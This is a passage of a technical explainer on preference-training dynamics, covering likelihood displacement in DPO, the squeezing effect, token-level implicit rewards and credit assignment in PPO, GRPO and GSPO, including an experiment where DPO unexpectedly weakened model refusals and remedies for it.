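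This has the same form as the condition for a falling chosen response, ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ > ‖g⁺‖², with hidden states in place of gradients. Computing it takes only a forward pass. Razin and colleagues derived it by setting the coefficient on every inner product of hidden states to 1. The true coefficients depend on the next-token probabilities and can be negative, but on average, more than 69% of them were positive.

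They tested the score on UltraFeedback and on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human preferences. They trained each of the three models from the one-token experiment separately on five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. The probability of the chosen responses rose in the lowest-scoring group and fell more as the score increased. Two other measures of similarity, the edit distance between the texts and the inner product of their last hidden states, did not predict displacement.

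Part of the score's success may come from response length. If all hidden states were the same vector h, the score would be n⁺(n⁻ − n⁺)‖h‖², where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses. A pair with 50 chosen and 100 rejected tokens would score 2,500‖h‖², and swapping the two responses would change the score to −5,000‖h‖². Real hidden states are similar enough for this to matter, since over 99% of their inner products were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response tended to be longer. Comparing the score with the plain difference in length would show how much the hidden states add.

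### When safety training weakens refusals

Displacement can make training have the opposite of its intended effect. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models from 2024 refuse unsafe requests more often, using 435 prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other responses, and a reward model chose the preferred response when both had the same label. The models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of prompts both responses were refusals.

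After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Both models showed similar falls on test prompts. The mechanism resembles that of training a model to prefer "No" over "Never". When both responses in a pair are refusals, DPO trains the model to make one more probable relative to the other, but not to keep refusing. Some of the probability that the refusals lost went to answers that complied.

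Training only on pairs in which both responses complied also lowered the refusal rate, so pairs with two refusals were not the only cause. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant response tended to have lower length-corrected CHES scores. When Razin and colleagues trained only on human-labeled pairs of this kind, the chosen responses became more probable and the refusal rate did not fall.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores, about 18 of 370, also prevented the fall. Adding a likelihood term to the loss did too, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Using fewer pairs means less training, which could explain a smaller fall but not a rise. Filtering leaves most of the data unused. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate dropped again when more were kept. Where responses fall into clear categories, keeping only pairs whose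 two responses come from different categories might achieve much of the same effect.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer a different explanation, the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of a rejected token mostly raises the probability of whichever token is already most likely. A simulation in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* shows this with three classes. The model first learns to predict class 0, and training then lowers the probability of class 1. Class 2 also becomes less probable, although training doesn't target it, and only class 0 gains probability.

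Razin and colleagues object that this squeezing effect can't fully explain displacement. Ren and Sutherland's analysis assumes one-token responses and fixed hidden states, and in that setting the chosen token's probability never falls. The term for the rejected response would lower it on its own, but the term for the chosen response offsets that decrease.

With one-token responses, squeezing cancels because the chosen and rejected terms act on the same distribution. In longer responses, it also cancels at the first token where the two differ, but after that their contexts differ too. The rejected term then squeezes the predictions in the rejected context with no chosen term to offset it, and shared parameters can carry the effect into the chosen context. Squeezing may therefore contribute to displacement, the drop in the preferred response's probability. Some later papers use the two names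 interchangeably, but squeezing comes from the rejected term alone, while displacement results from the whole update.

The 2026 paper also proposes a remedy for squeezing, logits-SAM. Before each update, the method shifts the output layer's weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss most. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. The paper shows theoretically that the rejected term amplifies prediction errors fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply, and that computing the gradient at the shifted weights dampens this amplification. Shifting only the output layer's weights keeps the extra training time to about 2–3%.

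In runs with GPT-2 (2019) and Pythia-2.8B, the method raised the probability of chosen responses, slowed the decline for rejected ones, and kept the model's most likely response from becoming more probable. On TL;DR, 89.6% of Pythia-2.8B's summaries beat those of the SFT model, compared with 84.2% under DPO. Making the detour 100 times larger reduced the share to 81.6%. The theory explains the effect of the rejected term, but it assumes fixed hidden states and so doesn't cover their movement, which Razin and colleagues consider essential.

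The paper repeats the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT, with these refusal rates:

| Training | Training prompts | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO after filtering out half the pairs by CHES | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| Filtering and logits-SAM | 93.2% | 87.7% |

DPO did far less damage here than in the original experiment, where the same model's rate on training prompts fell to 54.8%. The severity of displacement evidently depends on details of the training run. Filtering also worked with half the pairs, whereas Razin and colleagues could keep no more than 15%. The test results are consistent with a set of only 65 prompts. If the set was that small, DPO's fall on it amounts to one prompt, and the gain from logits-SAM over the original model amounts to two. Combining both remedies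 gave the clearest result, a gain of ten prompts.

### Separating the two halves of the update

The change in a response's log-probability shows the combined effect of the chosen and rejected terms. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured the two separately. They let the fully trained model answer a set of new prompts and treated these answers as the endpoints of training. They then went back to earlier checkpoints and computed how much each half of the update would raise the log-probability of the endpoints. To first order, the two scores are

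chosen: w⟨g⁺, e⟩, rejected: −w⟨g⁻, e⟩,

where e is the gradient of the endpoint's log-probability. The scores add up to the effect of the whole update.

When a method only lowered the probability of undesirable examples, the updates moved the model toward its endpoints throughout training. This is expected from the squeezing effect, since the lost probability must go to other outputs and can go to the same ones at every step. The pattern was different when Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on UltraFeedback. In their first test, which used prompts from the same dataset, the chosen term moved the model toward the endpoints, and the rejected term showed no clear effect in that direction.

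On prompts from another dataset of requests for help, the chosen term at first moved the model toward the endpoints and the rejected term moved it away. Later in training, the two reversed. In Qwen3-1.7B (2025), the rejected term likewise had a sustained effect toward the endpoints only in the later phase. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rejected term first acts more like a regularizer, which restrains the chosen term, and later helps shape the model's answers to unfamiliar prompts. They therefore adjusted the strength of the two terms by stage, and report better results than with the original methods.

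The reversal may have a simpler explanation. Chosen and rejected gradients often share a large component, which adds some amount to the chosen score and subtracts the same amount from the rejected score, so it cancels in the total. If this shared component first points toward the endpoints and later away from them, the two scores can swap signs even if the components that distinguish the responses contribute the same amount throughout. The results still show that the effect of a single rejected update on its own poorly predicts the rejected term's effect over a whole DPO run.

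### When a fall is expected

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, argue that the chosen responses should become less probable if the reference model has already learned to imitate them. Let q be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt. The average log-ratio of a chosen response is then

E_q[ log(π/π_ref) ] = KL(q ‖ π_ref) − KL(q ‖ π).

If SFT on the chosen responses has made the reference model match q exactly, the first term is zero, so the average log-ratio can only fall from its starting value of zero as the policy moves. For example, suppose two responses are equally common among the chosen ones and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, the first log-probability rises by 0.59 and the second falls by 1.61, for an average change of −0.51.

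The same identity limits how much the log-probability of chosen responses can rise when the reference model generates both responses and a judge picks the better one. In that case, q(y) = 2s(y)π_ref(y), where s(y) is the probability that response y beats another random response from the model. KL(q ‖ π_ref) is largest when s is spread evenly between 0 and 1, where it equals ln 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19. The average log-probability of chosen responses can therefore rise by at most 0.19, but it has no comparable limit on how far it can fall.

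This argument concerns the average over all responses that could have been chosen. The responses actually recorded in the dataset can still become more probable if the model memorizes them. SFT isn't necessary for displacement either, since Razin and colleagues found a similar effect in base models that had skipped it. The argument also doesn't determine which other responses become more probable. In the refusal experiment, the models had written both the chosen and rejected responses, so the chosen refusals had little room to become more probable. Probability could have shifted from them to other refusals, but it shifted to compliant answers instead.

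### When a fall is harmless

A lower probability for one particular text often has little practical effect. A response of 100 tokens with a typical token probability of 0.6 has a log-probability of about −51. If the log-probability falls by 10, the typical token probability drops only to 0.54. The model would almost never have produced that exact text even before the fall. If the probability goes to paraphrases of equal quality, users lose nothing. DPO has improved general chat models despite displacement, so Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign there.

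Displacement is less likely to be benign when few answers are acceptable. If a mathematics problem has one correct result, probability that leaves the correct solutions goes to wrong ones. Razin and colleagues suggest that this may explain earlier reports of DPO lowering scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. A fall in the recorded solution's log-probability is still harmless if the probability goes to another correct derivation, so checking the answers the model now writes is more informative than measuring that log-probability.

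The source of the chosen responses also matters. Yuan and colleagues argue that training should make these responses more probable when they come from a much stronger model or from human experts. When both responses come from the model in training, the chosen one may be only the better of two mediocre answers, and there is no reason to preserve its probability. Imitating a stronger model's responses does not always help either. The *Olmo 3* developers found that further SFT on such responses made their model worse.

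## Reading a reward for each token from the trained model

After DPO training, each token has a share of its response's implicit reward. In *From r to Q\**, Rafailov and colleagues argue that we can treat this share as a reward for the token itself. If so, we could use a DPO model to see which words made a response better or worse, even though its training labels covered only whole responses.

### A response as a series of decisions

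Rafailov and colleagues use reinforcement learning terms to describe a response as a series of choices instead of a single one. The state sₜ is the prompt plus all the tokens before position t. The action aₜ is the next token, which is appended to the text to give the state sₜ₊₁. Each action has a reward r(sₜ, aₜ), and the reward of the response is the sum over its tokens. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) state this sum as an explicit assumption in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*. The assumption is weak, because any total reward can be written as such a sum by giving the last token the whole reward and the others zero.

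The goal is still to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model. Two functions describe the best policy. The Q-function, Q(s, a), gives the value of writing token a in state s and continuing optimally. The value function, V(s), gives the value of the state before that choice. Value here means expected future reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The two functions satisfy

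Q(sₜ, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁),

V(sₜ) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a | sₜ) exp( Q(sₜ, a)/β ),

with V = 0 once the response has ended. The first line is the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a choice into its immediate reward and the value of what follows. The second makes V a kind of average of Q over the tokens that the reference model might write, tilted toward the better ones. The best policy reweights the reference model at each position:

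π(a | sₜ) = π_ref(a | sₜ) exp( [Q(sₜ, a) − V(sₜ)]/β ).

Taking logarithms and inserting the Bellman equation gives

β log[ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) ] = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

When we add this up over a response, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum telescopes, and since the value at the end is zero, only the first one remains:

β Σₜ log[ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) ] = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) − V(s₁).

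The term V(s₁) equals β log Z(x) and cancels in the margin for the same reason. This gives the same DPO loss, so we train the model the same way, but the new derivation changes how we can interpret the trained model.

Rafailov and colleagues include the term β log π_ref(a | s) in Q. This lets them identify Q with the model's logits, up to a scale factor, without changing the equation for the log-ratio.

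### What the log-ratio measures

According to this equation, β times the log-ratio is the token's own reward plus the change in expected future value. In reinforcement learning this quantity, Q − V, is the advantage of an action. A token with no reward of its own can still have a large advantage if it makes a good outcome more likely.

Suppose an Apollo answer earns one point, at its final full stop, if the year is right. Let β be 1, and let the reference model give the digit 9 a probability of 0.40 and all wrong digits 0.60 together. The value just before the digit is log(0.40e + 0.60), or about 0.52. It rises to 1 after a 9 or falls to 0 after an 8, and the later words about the astronauts don't change it. The best policy therefore has a log-ratio of +0.48 at the 9, −0.52 at the 8, and zero at every later token, so the log-ratio assigns credit to the digit even though the reward comes at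 the full stop.

A token's log-ratio also cannot exceed −log π_ref, because no probability exceeds 1. If the reference model gives a correct token a probability of 0.95, that token's log-ratio cannot rise above about 0.05. The log-ratio has no lower limit, so an error's log-ratio can be much larger in magnitude than a correct token's.

The derivation doesn't guarantee that the rewards are accurate. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every token-level reward function corresponds to exactly one optimal Q-function, and vice versa. Their proof works backward from the end of the response, which is possible because a growing text never returns to an earlier state. Any language model, however poor, is therefore optimal for some token-level reward. The log-ratio is an advantage under the reward the model has learned, and that reward may differ from the judge's standards. Yang and colleagues note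 that the quality of the training data determines how well the score measures a token's contribution.

### Different token rewards, same preferences

Even perfect preference data would not determine the reward of each token. We can choose any function Φ of the state that is zero at the end of a response and define a new reward:

r′(sₜ, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ).

This is potential-based reward shaping, with Φ as the potential. The added terms telescope as the values did, so each response's total changes only by −Φ(s₁), which is the same for all responses to a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues build on a 1999 proof that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and show that it also leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

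For example, "The Moon." and "The Sun." are both three-token answers to the question of where Apollo 11 landed. We set the potential to zero before the first token.

| Token | Original reward | Potential after the token | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" (in both answers) | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| "Moon" | +1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Full stop after "Moon" | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| "Sun" | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Full stop after "Sun" | 0 | 0 | −1 |

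The difference between the answers' total rewards comes entirely from the noun under the original rewards, but entirely from the full stop under the shaped rewards, which score "Moon" and "Sun" the same. The totals are +1 and −1 in both cases, so both reward functions give a probability of 0.88 that a judge will prefer "The Moon." We therefore can't find out which reward function is right by comparing complete answers, however many comparisons we collect.

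The log-ratio is the one of these equivalent rewards that results from using V as the potential. In their proof, Yang and colleagues include the value terms in the formula for the token reward and then drop them, leaving the log-ratio. Dropping them doesn't affect the comparison between responses, but it changes the reward of individual tokens. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, acknowledge this ambiguity and treat the log-ratio as a convention that gives reproducible numbers for a fixed policy and reference model.

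The log-ratios depend on the reference model. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives "Moon" and "Sun" a probability of 0.5 each after "The". The best policy's log-ratios are then +0.57 for "Moon" and −1.43 for "Sun". If the reference model instead gives "Moon" 0.9 and "Sun" 0.1, the log-ratios are +0.09 and −1.91. The log-ratio for "Moon" is 2 higher than the one for "Sun" in both cases, but "Moon" gets much less credit with the second reference model, which already gave it a high probability.

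### Errors inserted into summaries

Rafailov and colleagues examined token rewards in Pythia-2.8B (2023) after DPO training on TL;DR. They started with a correct summary of a Reddit post by a job applicant who had named a salary range of $38,000 to $45,000 and received an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level job. In a second version of the summary, they changed the offer to $250k and the job to a management position. They then computed the implicit reward of every token in both versions, using the SFT model as the reference.

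The altered words stood out, while the values for the rest of the summary changed little. The second error stood out even though it came after the first, so the model could still assess words that followed an error. Two more posts gave similar results, with "busted knee" standing out in a summary about a runner with shin splints and "iPhone" in one about choosing a video camera.

These examples are encouraging because the training labels never marked individual words. But Rafailov and colleagues describe the evidence as qualitative and call for a larger study. Three edited summaries are too few to show how often the method misses an error or flags a correct word. The inserted words are also surprising in context, and log-ratios vary more at positions where the reference model is uncertain. A useful control would be an equally surprising but correct change, such as writing out the salary in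 words.

 

Log-ratios can also concentrate on relevant words without preference training. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compares the log-probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B (2024) gives to the same text under two prompts, one with a detail about the user and one without. The differences are concentrated on words related to that detail. A model's predictions change most where the context matters, so concentrated log-ratios alone do not show that preference labels have taught a model which words are wrong.

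The derivation also applies to unfinished responses. The implicit rewards up to some position add up to the rewards so far plus the value of continuing, minus V(s₁). Rafailov and colleagues show that searching for the most probable text under the DPO policy amounts to searching for high reward, with the usual penalty, and needs no separate value network. They tested this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. On 256 posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, five beams improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%, but more beams lowered it. A model trained with PPO also improved with two beams and got worse with more. The gains are therefore not specific to DPO, and they are weak evidence about the accuracy of individual token rewards.

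### Examples of misplaced credit

*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a less favorable example. It examines two answers to a question that asks for the first of five numbers sorted in descending order. The correct answer is 99. DPO gave low rewards to a few wrong tokens, such as "13", but the rewards were otherwise nearly uniform and did not reflect subtler differences between the answers.

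Their own method gave higher rewards to phrases such as "descending order", partly because its loss puts extra weight on tokens that differ between the two responses. The phrase also appears in the question, and a reader might consider the number more important. On held-out pairs, their method ranked the chosen response higher 73.60% of the time, compared with 72.19% for DPO. This small difference is in ranking whole responses, so it doesn't show which method assigns better token rewards.

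Nearly uniform rewards would be a weakness if a few words usually decide a comparison. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 assign rewards to individual tokens in instruction-following and question-answering data. In the chosen instruction-following responses, 35.6% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the reward. If GPT-4's estimates are accurate, credit should be uneven but not limited to a handful of words.

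Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, show three tokens for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024), after DPO, had questionable rewards:

- The prompt asked for only the first letter of "Test" to be a capital, and the response was all in capitals. The reward was positive.
- The correct answer was one dog, and the response gave another answer. The reward was positive.
- The correct answer was 4, and the response gave it. The reward was not positive.

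The third case may not be a mistake. If the reference model was already almost certain of the 4, even a perfect policy would have a log-ratio close to zero there. The first two are more likely to be mistakes, since a positive log-ratio means training made the wrong token more probable. Zhou and colleagues chose these examples to show that their method does better, and they acknowledge that they knew of no benchmark for token-level rewards.

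They also tested whether DPO's token rewards could guide further training. Adding them to the DPO loss as token weights raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 47.0% to 49.8%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard from 35.9% to 36.9%. Using rewards that the model generated by comparing prompts for better and worse rewrites instead gave 50.8% and 40.3%. DPO's token rewards seem to contain some useful information, although benchmark scores don't measure whether they identify the right words.

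Zhao and colleagues cite *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) for the observation that implicit rewards can give too much importance to punctuation and line breaks. But giving these tokens weight isn't always wrong, because they can change the expected value of what follows. A line break may commit the response to a list, and a full stop may end an answer before a necessary explanation. Distinguishing these cases from noise would require comparing how responses continue with and without the token.

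### How token rewards change during training

Zhao and colleagues measured how stable these rewards are. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (2024) with DPO on 2,000 samples from UltraFeedback and tracked 200 samples across 15 checkpoints. At each checkpoint they ranked the tokens by the absolute size of their implicit reward. The top fifth of tokens early in training and the top fifth late in training overlapped by 56%. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 20%, so the early ranking partly predicts the later one, but many tokens enter or leave the top fifth during training.

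A separate experiment tracked how token weights changed during training with Se-DPO, the paper's own method, in which a small network weights each token based on its implicit reward and the reference model's entropy. The fifth of tokens with the highest weights early in training had only a 33.6% overlap with the top fifth at the end. The correlation with the final weights rose from 0.493 to 1.0, but the 1.0 comes from comparing the final checkpoint with itself. Because the small network was learning at the same time, these figures describe Se-DPO's weights rather than the rewards of ordinary DPO.

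Zhao and colleagues suggest that the token rewards in earlier work were noisy because they reflect an early stage of training, since the ranking of tokens gradually settles. The measurements don't establish this, because any quantity that stops changing will come to resemble its final value, and a ranking can settle on the wrong tokens. Showing that the rewards improve would require comparing each checkpoint's rewards with independent labels.

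They also measured how much each token's reward varied over the second half of training. The variance had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the reference model's entropy at that position. This fits the logit formula, because less predictable tokens receive larger pushes. Zhao and colleagues treat the variance as noise, but it also includes any real learning between checkpoints. The relationship was strongest for tokens with small rewards and weaker for those with large ones, so high entropy alone is not a good reason to dismiss a large reward.

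### Tests against labeled errors

The closest thing to an independent test is ProcessBench, a benchmark of 3,400 step-by-step math solutions written by language models. Human experts marked the earliest wrong step in each solution or confirmed that there was none (*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, 2025). The problems come from four sources, ranging from the grade-school GSM8K to the much harder Omni-MATH (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, 2026). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with an error and the accuracy on solutions without one, so a method that declares every solution correct scores zero.

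To use a DPO model for this test, researchers add up the token rewards and use the sums to judge each step. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) compares two sums: all the rewards from the start of the response to the end of the step, and only those within the step. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* reports results for a DPO model based on Llama 3.1 8B (2024), with and without the reference model.

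| DPO model and scoring | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, all tokens so far | 27.0 | 27.4 | 19.8 | 18.4 | 23.2 |
| *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, current step only | 32.1 | 32.7 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 27.8 |
| *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| The same, without the reference model | 57.7 | 42.6 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 42.8 |

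Scoring only the current step works better, as we would expect from the derivation. The rewards within a step add up to what the step earned plus the change in value over the step, so a mistake should produce a low sum. A total from the start of the response also includes credit for every earlier step, which can hide the mistake.

The averages range from 23.2 to 43.2, so the results depend heavily on the model and the scoring procedure. Even the best configuration is unreliable on the harder problems. Leaving out the reference model hardly changes the average, but it lowers the score on the easier problems and raises it on the harder ones. This suggests that much of the useful signal comes from the probability the policy assigns to a step, and less from how preference training changed that probability.

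ProcessBench labels steps, which usually contain many tokens. A model could correctly identify the step that contains an error while assigning most of the blame to harmless words within it. Testing the rewards for single tokens would require many pairs like the altered salary summary, with the exact wrong words marked by people. It would also require correct but equally surprising changes for comparison.

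## How credit is assigned when a separate reward model is used

Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model needs an advantage estimate for every token during training, because each update multiplies the gradient of a token's log-probability by that estimate. The reward model gives only one score per response, so the algorithm has to compute the token-level estimates itself. With DPO, researchers read token rewards from the model after training.

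### From one score to a reward for each token

Suppose someone asks where Apollo 11 landed, and the policy samples the four-token response "On the Moon." The reward model reads the finished text and gives it a score R of 1, whereas a wrong answer would get 0. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, describe how common implementations of PPO turn this score into token rewards:

rₜ = −β log[ π(yₜ | …) / π_ref(yₜ | …) ], plus R if yₜ is the last token.

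The logarithmic term is the KL penalty. It lowers a token's reward if the token has become more probable than under the reference model, and raises it if the token has become less probable. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this penalty contains no information about how to get a higher score.

PPO spreads the credit for the score with the help of a second network, the critic, which estimates the value V(sₜ) of an unfinished response. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes it from the reward model, which scores only complete responses and stays fixed while the critic learns. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) combines the rewards and the values. Without discounting, it computes

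δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

Aₜ = δₜ + λAₜ₊₁,

working backward from the last token, after which V and A are zero. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. In the following example, β is 0.1, and the log-ratios of the four tokens are 0.2, 0, 0.5 and 0.

| Token | Reward | Value before the token | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "On" | −0.02 | 0.50 | −0.02 | +0.38 | +0.43 |
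| "the" | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.42 | +0.45 |
| "Moon" | −0.05 | 0.50 | +0.35 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| Full stop | +1.00 | 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

At λ = 0, the advantage is δₜ alone, and most of the credit goes to "Moon", the word that raised the expected score from 0.50 to 0.90. At λ = 1, the advantage is the total reward from that token onward, minus the value before it. "On" then gets almost as much credit as "Moon", although it did not improve the answer. This excess averages out over many samples, because the same opening gets about −0.5 when the policy continues with "the Sun", but until then it adds noise to the updates.

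A lower λ reduces the noise but relies more on the critic. If the critic's value estimate after the correct answer, "Moon", had been only 0.50, δ would be −0.05 at "Moon" and +0.50 at the full stop. Training at λ = 0 would discourage the correct word and encourage the full stop, while at λ = 1 "Moon" would still have an advantage of +0.45. At the common setting of 0.95, earlier tokens receive much of the credit or blame for the result, so PPO's advantages differ less between tokens than they would if they came from the critic alone.

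The advantage replaces DPO's ±w, so the push on the logits is Aₜ(e − p) at the start of an update. If "Moon" has a probability of 0.5 and the full stop 0.95, their own logits receive pushes of about 0.22 and 0.005. PPO also clips each token separately. It divides a token's current probability by its probability when the policy sampled the response, and stops pushing once this ratio has moved too far in the direction of the advantage. With a clipping range of 0.2, "Moon" stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%.

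Replacing the critic is one way to test whether it is a weak point. VinePPO stops at intermediate positions, samples several continuations from each, and uses their average score as the value. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), VinePPO outperformed ordinary PPO in its own paper's comparisons on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. Better value estimates therefore helped, at least where a program could check the answers. The method requires extra text generation, which grows with the number of positions and continuations.

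### GRPO gives every token the same advantage

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without a critic. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and every token of response i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

If two of four answers about Apollo 11 score 1 and the other two score 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Every token in a correct answer, including "the", "Moon" and the full stop, then has an advantage of +1, and every token in a wrong answer has −1.

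Comparing responses within the group can still assign different credit to different tokens. If one response is "On the Moon." and another is "On the Sun.", the updates to "On" and "the" cancel, as they do for a shared prefix in DPO, while the updates to "Moon" and "Sun" have opposite signs. This works only where responses overlap. In long, independently written responses, the sign of the final score determines whether most tokens become more or less likely, including those in correct steps of a failed solution and irrelevant remarks in a successful one.

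When all responses in a group have the same score, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, sampled eight answers to each problem in two reasoning datasets and scored them as right or wrong. Only 46.9% of the problems in one dataset and 27.1% in the other had both right and wrong answers. A reward model's continuous scores are rarely identical, so preference training seldom has this problem. However, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences. Two responses with scores of 0.71 and 0.70 get advantages of +1 and −1, just like responses with scores of 1 and 0, even if the difference is only noise in the reward model.

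### What dividing by length does

GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens of each response, which divides each token's weight by the response's length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this introduces a bias. Each token in a short response gets a larger push than each token in a long one, upward if the response is correct and downward if it is incorrect. Training therefore favors shorter responses among correct responses and longer ones among incorrect ones.

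The table shows each token's weight at the start of an update for a group of four responses, two correct and two incorrect. For Dr. GRPO, which Liu, Chen and colleagues propose as a correction, the fixed divisor is 1,000.

| Method | Correct, 50 tokens | Correct, 200 tokens | Incorrect, 50 tokens | Incorrect, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.005 | +0.00125 | −0.005 | −0.00125 |
| DAPO | +0.002 | +0.002 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
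| Dr. GRPO | +0.000125 | +0.000125 | −0.000125 | −0.000125 |
| GSPO | +0.005 | +0.00125 | −0.005 | −0.00125 |

The overall scale matters little, because developers can adjust the learning rate. Dr. GRPO replaces the response length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the policy may generate, and drops the division by the standard deviation. *DAPO* (2025) divides by the total number of tokens in the group. All tokens within a group then have equal weight apart from sign, but tokens have less weight in groups with longer responses.

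Liu and colleagues found the same division by response length in five open-source implementations of PPO, including TRL's, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every training text has the same length. An experiment labeled PPO may therefore have GRPO's length bias.

To test their correction, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B (2024) on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, responses grew longer as the reward rose. They kept growing with GRPO after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect responses much shorter on five test sets. Since Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length term.

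Other experiments are consistent with this. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used only correct ones. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), incorrect responses tended to be longer than correct ones after Qwen3-1.7B-Base (2025) was trained with GRPO's averaging. Hard problems could contribute to that gap because they tend to lead to both long attempts and mistakes.

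The size of the bias is in dispute. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it has little effect in GRPO because correct and incorrect responses contribute about equally to a typical update. That balance could keep the average length stable, but it wouldn't stop correct responses from getting shorter while incorrect ones get longer.

### GSPO moves clipping to the whole response

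PPO and GRPO compute a probability ratio for each token, ρₜ, and clip each one separately. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

s = (ρ₁ρ₂ … ρ_T)^(1/T).

*HISPO* (2026) shows that GSPO's gradient gives each token in a response the weight sA/T before averaging over the group, where s is the response's length-normalized probability ratio, A is its advantage and T is its length in tokens. If one token in a 100-token response has doubled in probability and the others haven't changed, GRPO would no longer push that token in response to a positive advantage, because its ratio of 2 is outside the usual range. In GSPO, the ratio for the whole response is only about 1.007, so the token can still be pushed. But if s leaves the permitted range in the direction of the advantage, every token in the response stops contributing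 to the gradient. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* reports that GSPO clips a much larger share of tokens than GRPO and that length bias has a stronger effect in GSPO.

*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that GSPO's shared ratio obscures token-level credit. The shared ratio does give every token in a response the same weight, but GRPO's separate ratios also contain little information about credit. They measure how far each token's probability has moved since sampling, and a token that contributed nothing can move as far as one that determined the score. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with and without GSPO's ratio as a weight, keeping the clipping in both versions. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that the clipping matters more than the weight. A variant called GSPO-token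 allows a different advantage for each token, but *Glasseek* (2026) notes that it gives the same result as ordinary GSPO unless another method supplies those advantages.

### From checked answers to preferences

The experiments with Dr. GRPO and GSPO used answers that a program could check. The arithmetic of length normalization is the same for preferences, with "above the group's average score" in place of "correct". Even when a reward model scores one of two good responses only slightly higher, training can therefore be biased toward short responses among those above the average and long responses among those below it.

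The size of the effect may not carry over. Reward models can themselves favor longer responses, which could hide or reverse the trend in the winners. Liu and colleagues leave out the KL penalty because a rule that checks answers stays accurate however far the policy moves. A reward model, however, is most reliable on text similar to its training data, so preference training usually needs the penalty. In the form of GRPO that Mu and colleagues describe, the penalty is a separate term in the loss and doesn't change the advantages.

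### Spreading the score over the response

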